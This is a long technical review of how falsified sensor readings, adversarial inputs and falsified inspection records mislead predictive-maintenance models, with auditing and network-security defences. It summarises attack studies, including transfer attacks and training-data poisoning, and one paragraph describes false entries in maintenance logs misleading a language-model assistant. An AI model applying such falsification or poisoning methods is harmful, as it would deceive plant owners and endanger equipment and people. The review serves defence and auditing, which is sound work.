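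They measured error as the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error across engines. Large errors dominate the result. If a model misjudges four engines by 2, −3, 4 and 40 cycles, the RMSE is √(1629/4), or about 20 cycles, although three of the estimates are nearly right. Squaring also removes the sign, so the RMSE does not show whether the model retires engines too early or leaves them in service too long.

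Mode and colleagues altered three of the 21 sensors, either for 20 cycles or until the end of the engine's life. The false offset was constant in some tests and varied in others. These are the errors, in cycles, over 37 engines:

| Alteration of three sensors | GRU (best model) | CNN (worst model) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.36 | 7.50 |
| 20 cycles, constant | 17.64 | 31.46 |
| 20 cycles, varying | 19.30 | 46.91 |
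| To end of life, constant | 35.38 | 85.07 |
| To end of life, varying | 43.80 | 139.15 |

Mode and colleagues plotted the predictions of one engine's remaining life over time. When the false readings began, the GRU and LSTM estimates jumped to around 200 cycles, while the true figure was falling below 100. An engineer who saw only the new estimate could reasonably postpone maintenance. The CNN's estimate jumped above its starting value, and they concede that staff would probably suspect a fault in the engine or the software. Even a rise of dozens of cycles deserves a check if no repair is on record, because remaining life should fall as a machine runs.

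The shorter alteration lasted 20 cycles, but the predictions took more than 45 cycles to recover because the model uses a long window of past data (80 cycles in the best GRU). After staff correct a data problem, the assessment therefore remains doubtful until the false values have left the window. A GRU with a 70-cycle window was less accurate on genuine data, with an error of 6.89 cycles, but the false readings affected it least. This comparison covered only four networks on one dataset, so it is a reason to test different window lengths but not enough to establish a rule for choosing one.

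The claim that the attack is stealthy is much less well supported than the error figures. Mode and colleagues counted an alteration as undetected if the values stayed within the limits on the sensor's data sheet, and they ran no other detector. A reading well within those limits can still be wrong for the engine's speed or inconsistent with the 18 unaltered sensors.

The stated size of the change, 0.01% to 0.05%, also needs checking. On a temperature of 640 degrees, 0.05% is about a third of a degree, and it would be surprising if offsets that small in three inputs added 130 cycles to the error. The percentages may refer to a rescaled version of the data, in which case the real change was larger. Until someone repeats the experiment and reports the offsets in degrees and pressure units, it is safer to cite the paper for the effect than for the size of the change that caused it. The paper's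 discussion section also swaps the multiples for the long and short alterations with each other, so the figures in the results section are the ones to use.

### How much the attacker has to know

Unlike Mode and colleagues, later studies tailored the false values to the model. They call the result an adversarial input, meaning data altered specifically to make a model err. In *RobustPdM*, Kundu, Siddique and colleagues (2023), from the same laboratory as Mode, ran such tests on the same simulated engines without limiting the alterations to a few sensors. The best model's error rose from 5.77 to 40.56 cycles, and the others reached between 41 and 45. The abstract mentions an elevenfold increase, but the largest in the main results is 7.3-fold.

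The alterations raised some of the CNN's estimates and lowered others. For one engine, its prediction rose from 125 remaining hours to between 176 and 250. For another, it fell from 132 to between 70 and 97. The first error postpones maintenance and the second brings it forward, but both raise the RMSE.

Kundu and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needed to know the model. They tailored inputs to one network and gave them to the other three. The most damaging type of alteration produced errors of 26 to 46 cycles. In the worst cases, inputs tailored to a different model did as much harm as those tailored to the model itself. Keeping a model's design secret is therefore weak protection if an intruder can get similar data.

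It is less clear whether a person would have noticed the changes. Kundu and colleagues write that the altered signals look very similar to the originals, but they allowed changes of up to 0.3 on a rescaled axis that runs only from 0 to 0.8 in their plots. A shift of that size would normally be obvious on a trend chart. They ran no detector that could have answered the question.

Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, tested smaller changes and reported them more clearly. They used a version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark for decades, with 52 measurements and 28 types of fault. On unaltered data, three neural networks diagnosed the state of the plant with an accuracy of 0.89 to 0.91. The smallest alteration tested, 0.015 of a measurement's standard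 deviation, reduced accuracy to between 0.50 and 0.71 depending on the network and the type of alteration, and typically to about 0.55.

In one test by Pozdnyakov and colleagues, the attacker knew nothing about the network and had only a record of its inputs and outputs. With the smallest changes to the readings, accuracy fell to between 0.62 and 0.71. With changes twice as large, it fell to little more than 0.5, about the same as when the attacker knew everything about the network. They think this kind of attack is the easiest to carry out and potentially the most dangerous. A plant should therefore protect its archive of past readings and assessments as carefully as the model.

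### Why a noise test is not enough

When Pozdnyakov and colleagues added random noise of the same size as their smallest alteration, accuracy stayed at 0.89 or 0.90. A model can thus pass a noise test and still lose a third of its accuracy to deliberate changes of the same size. Noise tests help judge how a model will cope with poor sensors, but they provide almost no evidence about deliberate falsification.

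Claims that dissolved gas analysis (DGA) models for transformers are robust often rest on tests with random noise. *Robust deep neural network-based internet of things for power transformer fault diagnosis* (Moradi, Elsisi and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.19% accuracy and good performance with noise of up to 20%. That range covers the usual laboratory error but not the error of the less accurate online monitors. The test also does not show what happens when someone consistently falsifies the reading for one gas, because noise spreads errors in all directions.

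*Reliable IoT Paradigm With Ensemble Machine Learning for Faults Diagnosis* (2023) tested a DGA classifier on adversarial inputs as well as noise. The abstract describes the classifier as robust but gives no accuracy under attack. A utility considering such a product should ask for that figure, the size of the changes in ppm, and the number of gases changed. A classifier that takes a handful of gas readings is a very different target from one that takes 52 measurements, so the chemical plant results can't be used to estimate its accuracy under attack.

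### Missed faults, false alarms and wrong diagnoses

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (Habibollahi Najaf Abadi, 2021) tests falsified readings using vibration data from a laboratory motor whose bearings had deliberately machined defects. The hypothetical attacker knew which summary figures the system computed from the vibration and had similar data, but did not know the type of model. Results are given as F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and count both missed cases and false ones, so a score can fall sharply without the model missing many faults. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.83 for a random forest and from 0.96 to 0.52 for the worst model. A nearest-neighbour method, which compares each case with the most similar ones in the training data, stayed at 0.99.

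The paper also tabulates the random forest's individual decisions at a slightly smaller alteration. Of 3,693 samples from faulty bearings, it classified only 3 as healthy and assigned 204 to the wrong type of fault. Of 658 samples from healthy bearings, it classified 498 as faulty. About 70% of its mistakes were therefore false alarms, which would have prompted someone to look at the bearing. The alterations were designed to cause any error, not specifically a false all-clear, so this result doesn't show that faults are hard to hide. An attack designed to hide faults could produce the same F1 score with many more faulty bearings classified as healthy.

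Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines*, used 11 months of real SCADA records from one 3 MW turbine in Ireland to predict faults 30 minutes ahead. They raised readings by 40%, 60% or 80% in 40% of the test data. With readings raised by 80%, an LSTM's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 80.2%, and that of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. These changes are crude, because a wind speed that reads 80% too high would disagree with the neighbouring turbines and with the power output.

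An owner cannot tell from the study how many sensors were altered, because the text describes an attack on the wind-speed sensor but the formulas apply the change to the whole record. Under attack, recall (the share of real faults that the model catches) is almost identical to accuracy in nearly every row of the table. Tusher and colleagues may have averaged recall over healthy and faulty records, in which case it does not show how many faults the models missed. The abstract mentions a 28% loss of recall, which does not match the table.

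Their figures also come from a dataset in which they had made faults as common as normal operation, whereas only 1.1% of the original records precede a fault. A model that catches every fault and wrongly flags 2% of healthy records would score 99% on the balanced data. On a turbine that logs a record every ten minutes, or 52,560 a year, the same model would flag about 580 records correctly and about 1,040 wrongly. Nearly two in three warnings would be false even without any falsified data.

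### A tampered fan in a working factory

Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, ran the only experiment here that involved physically tampering with working equipment. With the maintenance staff of a Greek textile-fibre factory, they disturbed a ventilation fan in five ways during planned production stops. They then fed the sensor data to four networks they had already trained to recognise three faults and normal operation. No one edited the data, and the sensors accurately measured conditions at their locations.

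Their most robust network, ResNet50-1D, responded as follows:

| Disturbance | Most frequent classification |
|---|---|
| Vibration sensor moved slightly | Normal, 50.4% |
| Loosened motor foot | Support cracking, 66.9% |
| Bearing fitted badly on a worn shaft | Normal, 68.7% |
| Loosened bearing cap | Bearing fault, 61.2% |
| Weight added to the impeller | Impeller imbalance, 89.3% |

Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues count all five as misclassifications because the network had not learned these disturbances as faults. An engineer would probably judge them differently. An impeller with a weight stuck to it really is unbalanced, so the last result is a good diagnosis. The serious failure is the badly fitted bearing, a real defect that the network usually classified as normal. The moved sensor is an intermediate case. The fan was healthy, so "normal" was correct, but 35.8% of the classifications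 were false reports of cracking, and staff could not have learned from any of the classifications that the sensor had moved.

The attack used physical access, and a technician who checked the sensor's mounting and the shaft would have found the cause. The researchers note that they tested one fan on one production line and ran each experiment once.

### Training on altered data, and what it costs

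The usual way to harden a model is adversarial training. The owner adds altered examples to the training data and labels them with the machine's true condition, so the model learns to give the right answer despite the alterations. The correct labels distinguish this from data poisoning.

Adversarial training works well against the alterations that the model has trained on. It reduced the error of Kundu and colleagues' best model under attack from 40.56 cycles to about 7. The model's error on genuine data rose only from 5.77 to 5.90, and across their four models the increase was between 2% and 4%. But they tested the models only on the kinds of alteration used in training. Oddly, they also report that under a much larger alteration, the adversarially trained model's error was 5.65 cycles, lower than on genuine data.

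Pozdnyakov and colleagues found a much larger loss of accuracy on genuine data, from 0.90 to 0.77, when they trained a network on alterations of many sizes. That network kept an accuracy of 0.72 or more against every alteration they tried, and mostly around 0.76. When they trained it on a single type and size of alteration, it kept its 0.90 on genuine data but was not protected against larger or smaller changes.

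Suppose the ordinary model is right 90% of the time on genuine data and 55% on falsified data, while the hardened model is right 77% of the time on both. If a share p of the readings is false, the ordinary model's average accuracy is 0.90 − 0.35p, which falls below 0.77 only when p exceeds 0.37. Very few plants will ever have that large a share of their readings falsified, so the ordinary model is more accurate on average in nearly all of them. The case for hardening therefore depends on the harm particular errors could do, for example where one false all-clear could destroy a transformer. An owner could also run both models and investigate when they disagree.

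Other defences gave uneven results in the same tests. With one, a network's accuracy was 0.87 against one type of alteration but 0.23 against another. Pozdnyakov and colleagues proposed combining adversarial training with rounding the data to a fixed set of values. This kept accuracy at 0.89 on genuine data but let it fall to 0.42 under the hardest alterations. A vendor's claim that a product resists attack is therefore of little use unless the vendor lists the attacks.

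In the wind-turbine study, adversarial training barely reduced the LSTM's accuracy on genuine data and raised its accuracy under the strongest alterations from about 80% to about 94%. The paper's conclusion recommends XGBoost instead, citing accuracy above 98.9% even under severe attack, but in the paper's table this is true of only one of the three types of alteration. For the other two, XGBoost scored 96.1% with or without adversarial training. Tusher and colleagues also tried passing the readings through an autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input to resemble normal data, before giving them to the LSTM. This kept accuracy at about 89% under attack but reduced it from 94.3% to 90.1% on genuine data.

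The factory study achieved 96.5% accuracy by retraining the last stage of its network on examples of the five disturbances. This required labelled records of tampering on that particular fan. Most plants have no such records, and creating them means disturbing a machine on purpose.

### From benchmarks to working equipment

None of the six studies with attack results ran a detector alongside the model, so the last column of the table is only a judgement about what might have exposed the alteration.

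| Study | Equipment | Assumed access | Effect | What might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode and colleagues | Simulated engines | Three of 21 sensors | RUL error from 5.36 to 43.8 cycles (best model), 7.50 to 139.15 (worst) | Remaining life rising without a repair |
| Kundu and colleagues | Simulated engines | Sensor data, with or without the model | RUL error from 5.77 to 40.56 cycles (best model) | The size of the shift on a trend chart |
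| Pozdnyakov and colleagues | Simulated chemical plant | 52 measurements, with or without the model | Accuracy from 0.90 to about 0.55 | Comparison with an untouched copy of the readings |
| Habibollahi Najaf Abadi | Laboratory bearings | Computed summary figures | F1 from 1.00 to 0.83 (random forest), 0.96 to 0.52 (worst model) | Recalculating the figures from the raw vibration |
| Tusher and colleagues | One real wind turbine | Wind speed, possibly more | Accuracy from 94.3% to 80.2% (LSTM), 99.0% to 96.1% (XGBoost) | Neighbouring turbines, power output |
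| Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues | One real factory fan | Hands on the machine | Badly fitted bearing classified as normal 68.7% of the time | Inspection of the sensor and shaft |

The simulated results are probably a poor guide to the size of the effect on real equipment. The chemical plant networks were fragile even without an attacker, and random noise of 0.06 of a standard deviation reduced the GRU's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.54. A diagnostic system that sensitive would hardly work with ordinary sensors, so some of its weakness under attack may come from training on unrealistically clean data. Much cruder changes to the real turbine's readings had less effect, but the task and the type of alteration were too different for a direct comparison.

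The ranking of models does not carry over from one machine to another either. Random forests suffered badly on the laboratory bearings but held up fairly well on the turbine. Adu-Gyamfi's transformer classifier showed that accuracy on genuine data does not carry over to falsified data.

Real plants could also be easier to deceive than the benchmarks, because genuine readings drift, drop out and disagree with one another, which makes a false value harder to detect. The studies are more convincing about the direction of effects than about their size, since the same patterns recur across different data. Deliberate changes do far more harm than random ones of the same size, and keeping the model secret does not prevent them.

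These studies all tested models that learned one task from one dataset. Some suppliers now offer time-series foundation models, which train on many kinds of sequential data and then work on a new machine with little or no retraining. Broader training might make them less sensitive to small changes in the readings. But many owners would share the same model, and the transfer results on simulated engines suggest that alterations prepared against one copy would work on others. These experiments cannot show which effect is larger, so a supplier should provide separate tests.

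An owner can learn more from a small test on the plant's own data than from any of these figures. The test shifts each sensor's readings in a copy of last year's records by the error its calibration allows, then reruns the assessments. Suppose a utility does this for 200 transformers, shifting the gas readings by 35%, an error some online monitors show in normal service, and 30 units change from "healthy" to "investigate" or back. A false reading could change the verdict on those 30 while looking like ordinary monitor error, so they are the first candidates for more frequent laboratory samples.

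## Checking inspection logs and training records

The experiments above altered measurements before they reached a trained model. An AI health assessment also depends on records that people write, such as inspection logs, repair histories and the test report that came with the machine. These need different checks from live readings, partly because staff can rarely repeat the observation behind a record. If today's gas reading looks wrong, a technician can draw another oil sample, but nobody can go back to check whether a pump was leaking in March 2019. Staff can also compare a sensor with others that respond to the same heat or load, whereas a log entry such as "no leak found" may be the only evidence about that inspection.

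Written records provide the labels a model learns from and the text a language-model assistant reads. The staff and contractors who write these records are best placed to falsify them, because their jobs already give them the access they need.

### Transformer test reports at Mitsubishi Electric

In April 2022 the Japanese manufacturer Mitsubishi Electric disclosed that its transformer factory in Ako had been sending out false test reports. According to the company's *Notice Regarding Improper Quality Control Practices for Transformers* (2022), staff ran some insulation tests at a lower voltage than the standards required but reported the required voltage. When measured temperatures or energy losses exceeded the limit, staff reported values within it.

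Of the 8,363 large transformers the factory had shipped since 1982, 3,384 were affected by at least one improper practice. The share was 77% for units sold abroad and 26% for those sold in Japan. These figures include units whose design departed from the company's guidelines, so fewer may have had false reports. The company did not date the first false entry, and the falsification could have lasted for any part of those 40 years.

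Models of a transformer's ageing commonly use the factory temperature test to estimate how hot the winding gets under load. If the reported temperature was too low, the model underestimates ageing for as long as the unit runs, which can be decades. Mitsubishi Electric did not publish the differences between the measured and reported values, so outsiders cannot calculate the effect on a particular unit.

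An outside committee found the problem, which no customer had reported, while investigating the whole company after false inspections of railway air conditioners came to light at another factory in June 2021. The committee sent a questionnaire to 55,302 employees, and 93% answered. Mitsubishi Electric's *Update on Investigation into Improper Quality Control Practices* (2022) reports a final total of 197 cases across the company. It classed 112 of them as intentional, and managers were involved in 62 of those.

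The transformer factory held a certificate under ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, and the certifier suspended it only after the disclosure. Mitsubishi Electric confirmed that staff at the air-conditioner factory had created programs to produce the inspection records for some tests automatically, so a supplier's records can be false even if no one typed them by hand.

### Skipped rounds at American nuclear plants

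Operators at nuclear plants walk set routes to check equipment. On 1 March 1992 a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared an operator's log with the security computer's record of door openings. The operator had marked several areas satisfactory, but the door records showed no entry to some of them. Random comparisons at Oyster Creek in New Jersey exposed the same practice, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told plant owners in *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992). The NRC then sent inspectors to look for mismatches at plants across the country. In October 1993, in *Verification of Plant Records*, it reported at least one mismatch at about 30 sites.

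The practice continued, and the table lists four later cases. They come from the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*, an NRC news release (2018) and an NRC letter, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Office of Investigations Report 2-2023-003 and Apparent Violation* (2024). The dates for Waterford 3 are from Insurance Journal (2016).

| Plant | What staff falsified | How long | What exposed it |
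|---|---|---|---|
| Farley, Alabama | Four contract workers logged fire patrols they had not made | September to December 2011 | Not in the NRC's summary |
| Waterford 3, Louisiana | Seven people logged fire patrols they had not made | July 2013 to April 2014 | Not in the NRC's summary; a supervisor had information and did not act |
| Vogtle, Georgia | At least 13 operators logged equipment rounds they had not completed | August to October 2016 | An NRC inspection |
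| Hatch, Georgia | One technician copied old radiation surveys | Eight times, August to November 2021 | Repeated readings and personal radiation records |

The NRC knew of no equipment problem that the Vogtle operators had missed. In 2019 the NRC cited Waterford 3 again, this time because operators had often skipped parts of their rounds. The owner had found that problem itself.

The Hatch case is the most useful to an auditor because two separate checks exposed it. The plant's owner first noticed that a technician's readings were identical to earlier ones from the same locations. The technician admitted to four false surveys and said that reusing old results was common practice when the new numbers were close, but colleagues did not confirm this. The owner then found four more false surveys in the technician's dosimetry, the record of how much radiation a worker has received. The technician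 had not received the expected dose, which colleagues had picked up when they surveyed the same areas. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals* records the final notice of violation, in August 2024.

### A selection of genuine data at Chubu Electric

The largest recent case involves earthquake data. Chubu Electric Power wanted to restart its Hamaoka nuclear plant in central Japan and had to show the regulator how strongly the ground there might shake. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company said it had collected 20 seismic waves at random and chosen data close to their average. It had actually asked a contractor to pick favourable data from more than 1,000 waves, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. The same method could be used on maintenance records or any other archive.

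Chubu Electric has admitted that the selection began by 2012. *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) cites a source who told Kyodo News that it may have started after a 2009 earthquake. The regulator broadly accepted the company's estimate in 2023 and learned of the deception only in February 2025, from a whistleblower (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*). The company made it public in January 2026. In July, the regulator's staff said that Chubu Electric had overwritten data after the investigation began, and the regulator's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, told reporters, "We suspect there was a cover-up" (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026)).

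Simpler false inspection certificates also still occur. In August 2026 a court in Victoria, Australia, fined a licensed electrical inspector who admitted certifying four home batteries in 2025 without inspecting them, according to Energy Safe Victoria's *Electrical inspector fined $5,000 for falsely certifying home battery installs* (2026).

Comparing records exposed falsification at Seabrook and Hatch, where individuals were saving themselves effort. At Mitsubishi Electric and Chubu Electric, where the falsification was organised and went on for years, employees' answers and a whistleblower exposed it. An owner therefore needs a way for staff to report false records to someone outside their line of management, especially because the supervisor at Waterford 3 did nothing.

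### How false records change a model

If a pump's vibration rises over several months while an operator who has stopped making rounds keeps entering "satisfactory", a model trained on these records receives the rising vibration labelled as healthy. With enough such examples, it learns to treat early wear as normal, including in other pumps of the same type. This is data poisoning even if the operator didn't know about the model. Fault records are usually scarce, so a few mislabelled ones can matter. Adu-Gyamfi's transformer classifier, for example, had fewer than 100 records for each kind of fault on average.

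The usual accuracy test may not reveal the damage, because the test records come from the same archive. Suppose the test records include 50 real faults, 20 of which staff logged as healthy. A model that has learned the same mistake catches the other 30 and rates the 20 as healthy. Its measured recall is 100% (30 of 30), but its true recall is 60% (30 of 50).

A baseline can become wrong even when every label is correct. Many systems recalculate what is normal for a machine from its recent data, so that seasons and ageing do not cause constant alarms. If the readings shift slowly enough, the baseline shifts with them and no alarm sounds. The shift may come from a deliberate change, a drifting sensor or a real fault developing gradually.

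*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) tested neural networks that retrain on recent operating data, using synthetic data and data from a real industrial system. It assumed an attacker who could falsify some sensors' signals during training, and found that the poisoned detectors missed attacks they should have caught. Because those networks were built to detect intrusions, the result is better evidence that poisoning can work than of how much it would damage a model of transformer or pump health. A supplier that retrains its model on customers' data should be able to show its own measurements of that damage.

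Researchers have also repeatedly shown that false or planted text, and false telemetry, can mislead language-model assistants that read it. In a maintenance archive, copied entries may be a more common danger. If an operator has pasted "no leak found" into twelve monthly logs, an assistant may report that twelve consecutive inspections found no leak. The engineer would take that as strong evidence, although nobody may have looked at the pump all year. The assistant should show the entries behind its answer, with the author and time of each, so that the engineer can see that one person wrote all twelve in the same words. It also should not have permission to close work orders or change alarm limits, because it could act on a false entry before anyone had read it.

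### Start with the change history

An auditor should first find out where each record came from and who has changed it since, because later checks are unreliable on data that someone has already tidied. The system should keep the author, the time of the inspection, the time of the entry, the instrument, and the old value and reason for every correction. The auditor should compare the inspection and entry times. If the log for a four-hour round shows thirty entries saved within two minutes at the end of the shift, the auditor should ask how the operator works.

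The alleged overwriting at Chubu Electric shows why past records must be kept where the people under review cannot alter them. A simple arrangement is to give a dated copy of the logs and training data to a department that does not run the equipment, along with a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

A record with a clean history can still be false. Mitsubishi Electric's reports could have passed this check because the first value entered was already false. For important tests, the auditor should therefore ask for the file the instrument saved and compare it with the report. The auditor should also ask how many results exist and who chose the ones in the archive. Every wave that Chubu Electric submitted could have been genuine, and only a list of the rejected ones would have exposed the selection.

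### Compare the log with a trace its author does not control

Door and dosimetry records worked as checks on the logs because the people who wrote the logs did not produce those records. At a substation, the equivalent might be the gate's access log, the service vehicle's location record, the data stored in the test instrument or the laboratory's receipt for an oil sample. These can show that a visit did not happen, but not that a technician who entered the building looked at the right machine.

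A small random sample can be enough to detect false entries. If 5% of entries are false and the comparison would expose each of them, a sample of 60 will include at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only 1% are false, the probability falls below half, and the auditor would need about 300 entries to reach 95%. False entries tend to come from particular shifts or people, so the sample should include every shift and every contractor.

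A mismatch is a reason to ask questions before accusing anyone. The NRC found that some operators thought their signature meant only that somebody had done the round. At one plant, staff could not reasonably have finished the rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to keep changing in and out of protective clothing. Several plants found that staff were thorough on the first tour of a shift and much less so on the second. Labels from second tours may therefore deserve less weight in training the model, even where every signature is honest.

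### Look for repeated readings and odd digits

Genuine measurements vary, and people who invent or copy them often leave too little variation. How much repetition is suspicious depends on the instrument. Suppose staff read the vibration of 40 pumps once a week, to the nearest 0.1 mm/s. On rounds that a supervisor witnessed, a reading matched the previous week's 20% of the time. The chance that six readings in a row from one pump are identical is then 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100, because five readings must each match the one before.

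Six identical readings in a row are very weak evidence of falsification when an auditor is checking a year of records for 40 pumps. Each pump's 52 readings have 47 places where a run of six could begin, which makes 1,880 across all the pumps. The chance of a run beginning at any one of them is 0.00032, so about 0.6 such runs are expected by chance. A run of ten is much stronger evidence, because only about 0.0009 are expected across all the pumps in a year.

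The calculation assumes that each match is independent of the last, which may not be true for a pump under a very steady load. A stuck gauge, or a form that fills in last week's value by default, also produces long runs. To tell these causes apart, an auditor can check whether the run continues when somebody else does the round. If it stops each time, the gauge is probably fine.

The last digits of readings are a weaker clue. If the readings are precise enough, these digits should be spread almost evenly from 0 to 9, and in invented numbers they often are not. But many honest people round an analogue dial to the nearest 0 or 5, so auditors should compare each person's readings with those of other staff who read the same dial. In test reports, values near the limit are a better clue. If staff replace failing results with passing ones, as they did at Ako, the reports may show many results just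 inside the limit and almost none outside it. The same pattern can appear when manufacturers design close to the limit and rework units that fail, so an auditor who sees it should ask for the records of failed tests. If a factory has thousands of units and no failures on file, the auditor should ask for an explanation.

### Keep a reference set that nobody retrains on

The owner can protect against gradual changes by keeping a fixed set of well-verified cases separate from the working archive. Good candidates are machines that engineers opened and inspected, and oil samples whose results came straight from the laboratory. The set must include healthy machines as well as faulty ones. The people who retrain the model should be able to run it on these cases but not edit them.

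A fixed baseline can catch slow drift that a moving one misses. Suppose a transformer's methane was 60 ppm when engineers last confirmed that it was healthy, the reading then rises by 5% every quarter, and an alarm sounds if a reading is more than 20% above the baseline. If the software resets the baseline each quarter to the previous quarter's value, the alarm never sounds, although methane reaches 108 ppm after three years. With the baseline fixed at 60 ppm, the alarm sounds in the fourth quarter, at 73 ppm. The owner can use both baselines, since the moving one handles seasonal changes better.

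A reference set also becomes outdated. It will not cover new types of machine, and an oil change or major repair can invalidate a unit's baseline. When that happens, engineers should add a new dated set and keep the old one so that a later auditor can see what changed. Factory test values are only as reliable as the factory that reported them. In its notice, Mitsubishi Electric offers customers special inspections of units already in service. A new measurement from such an inspection, witnessed by the owner's staff, would be a better starting point than the original report.

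### Review before retraining

False records become part of the model during retraining, so the last good opportunity to stop them is just before it begins. At that point, someone who did not write the records should see a list of the records added and labels changed since the last version. The reviewer should look most closely at labels changed from "faulty" to "healthy" and, for a sample of them, ask for physical evidence such as a photograph, a replaced part or a laboratory report.

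The owner should then run both the old and new models on the reference set and the current fleet. If the new model misses a verified fault that the old one caught, the owner should not put it into service until someone has found the records that caused the miss. In the fleet results, the reviewer should look first at machines whose rating changed from "investigate" to "healthy" with no repair on file. Keeping the old model and its training data lets the owner revert if a problem appears later.

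The owner also has to decide what to do with the other work of someone who has falsified records. At Hatch, investigators found eight false surveys in a year of the technician's results, but a survey without a matching trace could also be false. It is safer to leave all of that person's unconfirmed entries for the period out of the training data, and to have someone else inspect the machines that depended on them.

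## Securing readings between the sensor and the model

Clean training records do not protect a model from false live readings. To protect live readings, an owner has to check who could change a value at each stage between the sensor and the model. Two of the available protections are signing and one-way links. Signing attaches a short code to a message so that the receiver can check which device sent it and whether anyone altered it on the way. A one-way link is hardware that passes data out of a network and lets nothing back in.

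The table follows a transformer reading from the machine to the model.

| Point | Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Locks, seals, a door alarm | Visits that nobody notices | Staff and contractors with keys | Small, plus time to follow up alarms |
| Sensor and transmitter | Write-protect setting, regular calibration | Casual changes to settings, slow drift | False values between calibrations | Technician visits |
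| Gas monitor | Updated firmware, unique passwords, no direct internet connection | Most remote intruders | Intruders with a valid login, unknown flaws | Staff time |
| Field network | Signed messages | Changes in transit, impostor devices | False values from the device that signs | New hardware, licences, key management |
| Gateway | Short list of allowed connections, one-way link | Intruders from the office or supplier side | False readings on their way out | Equipment, loss of remote servicing |
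| Data store | A single account that can write, dated copies | Quiet edits to past readings | Values already false on arrival | Storage, administration |
| Model input | Saved copy of what the model received | Unexplained differences between store and model | Values already false in the store | Storage |

None of these protections can correct a value that was already false when it reached them, so a secure database can still hold wrong readings from an unprotected monitor.

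### The machine and its transmitter

A transmitter turns a sensor's physical response into a signal that a controller can read, often an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA). Most transmitters have no means of authentication. Joe Weiss, a control-system engineer and consultant, has campaigned about this for years. In comments to the US Department of Energy, Weiss (2021) reported that a pressure transmitter had failed 69 of 138 security requirements. That is exactly half, although in Control Global's *Cybersecurity regulations assume a security posture for Level 0 devices* he writes that a modern pressure transmitter could not meet most of them. ("Level 0" is the industry's term for sensors and the devices that move equipment.)

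An owner can rarely add security to a transmitter that lacks it, so most of the protection is physical. The factory fan experiment showed that a moved sensor or a badly fitted bearing can mislead a model without anyone altering the data. Locks keep strangers away from the machine but do not stop a contractor with a key. A door alarm helps with this if somebody checks the openings against the work orders.

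Calibration catches errors that locks and signatures would not reveal. Suppose a technician replaces a temperature transmitter and leaves it set for 0–200 °C, while the controller expects 0–150 °C. At a true 100 °C, the transmitter sends 12 mA, the middle of its range, and the controller displays 75 °C. Every later stage then processes the wrong figure correctly, but a technician with a reference thermometer would find the error in minutes.

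### Gas monitors as networked devices

An online gas monitor is a small networked computer on a machine that may run for 40 years. Rahimpour, Tusek and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity Challenges of Power Transformers*, reviewed the risks of transformers with such equipment, which the large manufacturers began to launch around 2018. They found little earlier research, but they cite risk modelling by a South Australian utility that rated data from the equipment level, where these monitors sit, as the highest risk in a substation.

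Rahimpour and colleagues conclude that false data passing through a DGA unit could make signs of real stress look harmless, with results ranging from an unnecessary outage to a failure. Their review draws on a study by B. Ahn, who examined two commercial DGA systems and built a threat model, an organised list of ways to attack a system. Ahn identified threats at the device, in the substation's network and through remote access.

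The two works establish that false readings can enter through a gas monitor. A threat model does not show how likely this is, or that anyone has done it to a working transformer. A laboratory oil sample would be the natural way to catch the false readings. Rahimpour and colleagues also call false data injection the most common attack, but this reflects what researchers study, not what intruders have mostly done.

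CISA's 2022 advisory *Hitachi Energy TXpert Hub CoreTec 4* describes flaws in a digital transformer monitor that could have let an attacker change its configuration. CISA rated the flaws 6.0 out of 10 for severity. A monitor's settings affect every reading it produces, so an owner should keep a dated copy of those settings and compare it with the live ones after each service visit.

Falsified temperature readings carry an extra risk because the cooling fans and pumps may depend on them. If a falsely low reading keeps the fans off, the winding overheats while the model receives the same low reading. A separate temperature gauge wired directly to the fans would keep the cooling independent of the monitor.

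### Signing messages between devices

Suppose a monitor sends the message "methane 120 ppm, 08:00, number 5012" with a code calculated from that text and a secret key. The gateway has a key for checking the code. If someone changes 120 to 60 on the way, the code no longer matches the text and the gateway can reject the message. If someone resends the original the next day, the gateway can reject it because its number and time are out of date. Signing a message this way leaves the reading legible. Hiding it would require encryption, which a gas reading seldom needs.

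Power-system equipment exchanges readings in standard message formats called protocols. The IEC's 62351 series specifies security measures for the main ones, including DNP3, which many utilities use for SCADA. According to a commentary on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, an early secure version of DNP3 relied on secret keys installed in every device. A later version, which reached its first devices in 2013, also let owners replace the keys remotely. Many users did not know about these features.

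Thirteen years later, much installed equipment still sends unsigned readings. Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades, according to a CISA statement quoted by the government-technology news site MeriTalk. CISA interviewed owners and operators in five sectors, including energy and water, to find out why so few use them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the answers, which CISA published in February 2026. Upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component originally did, sometimes with a licence fee on top. Many operators also assumed that security meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace.

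Operators also worried about delay, since one standard allows some protection messages only 3 milliseconds from end to end. This is a fair objection for a relay that has to trip a breaker, but it barely applies to condition monitoring. If a gas monitor reports every four hours, signing could take a full second and use only 1/14,400 of the interval.

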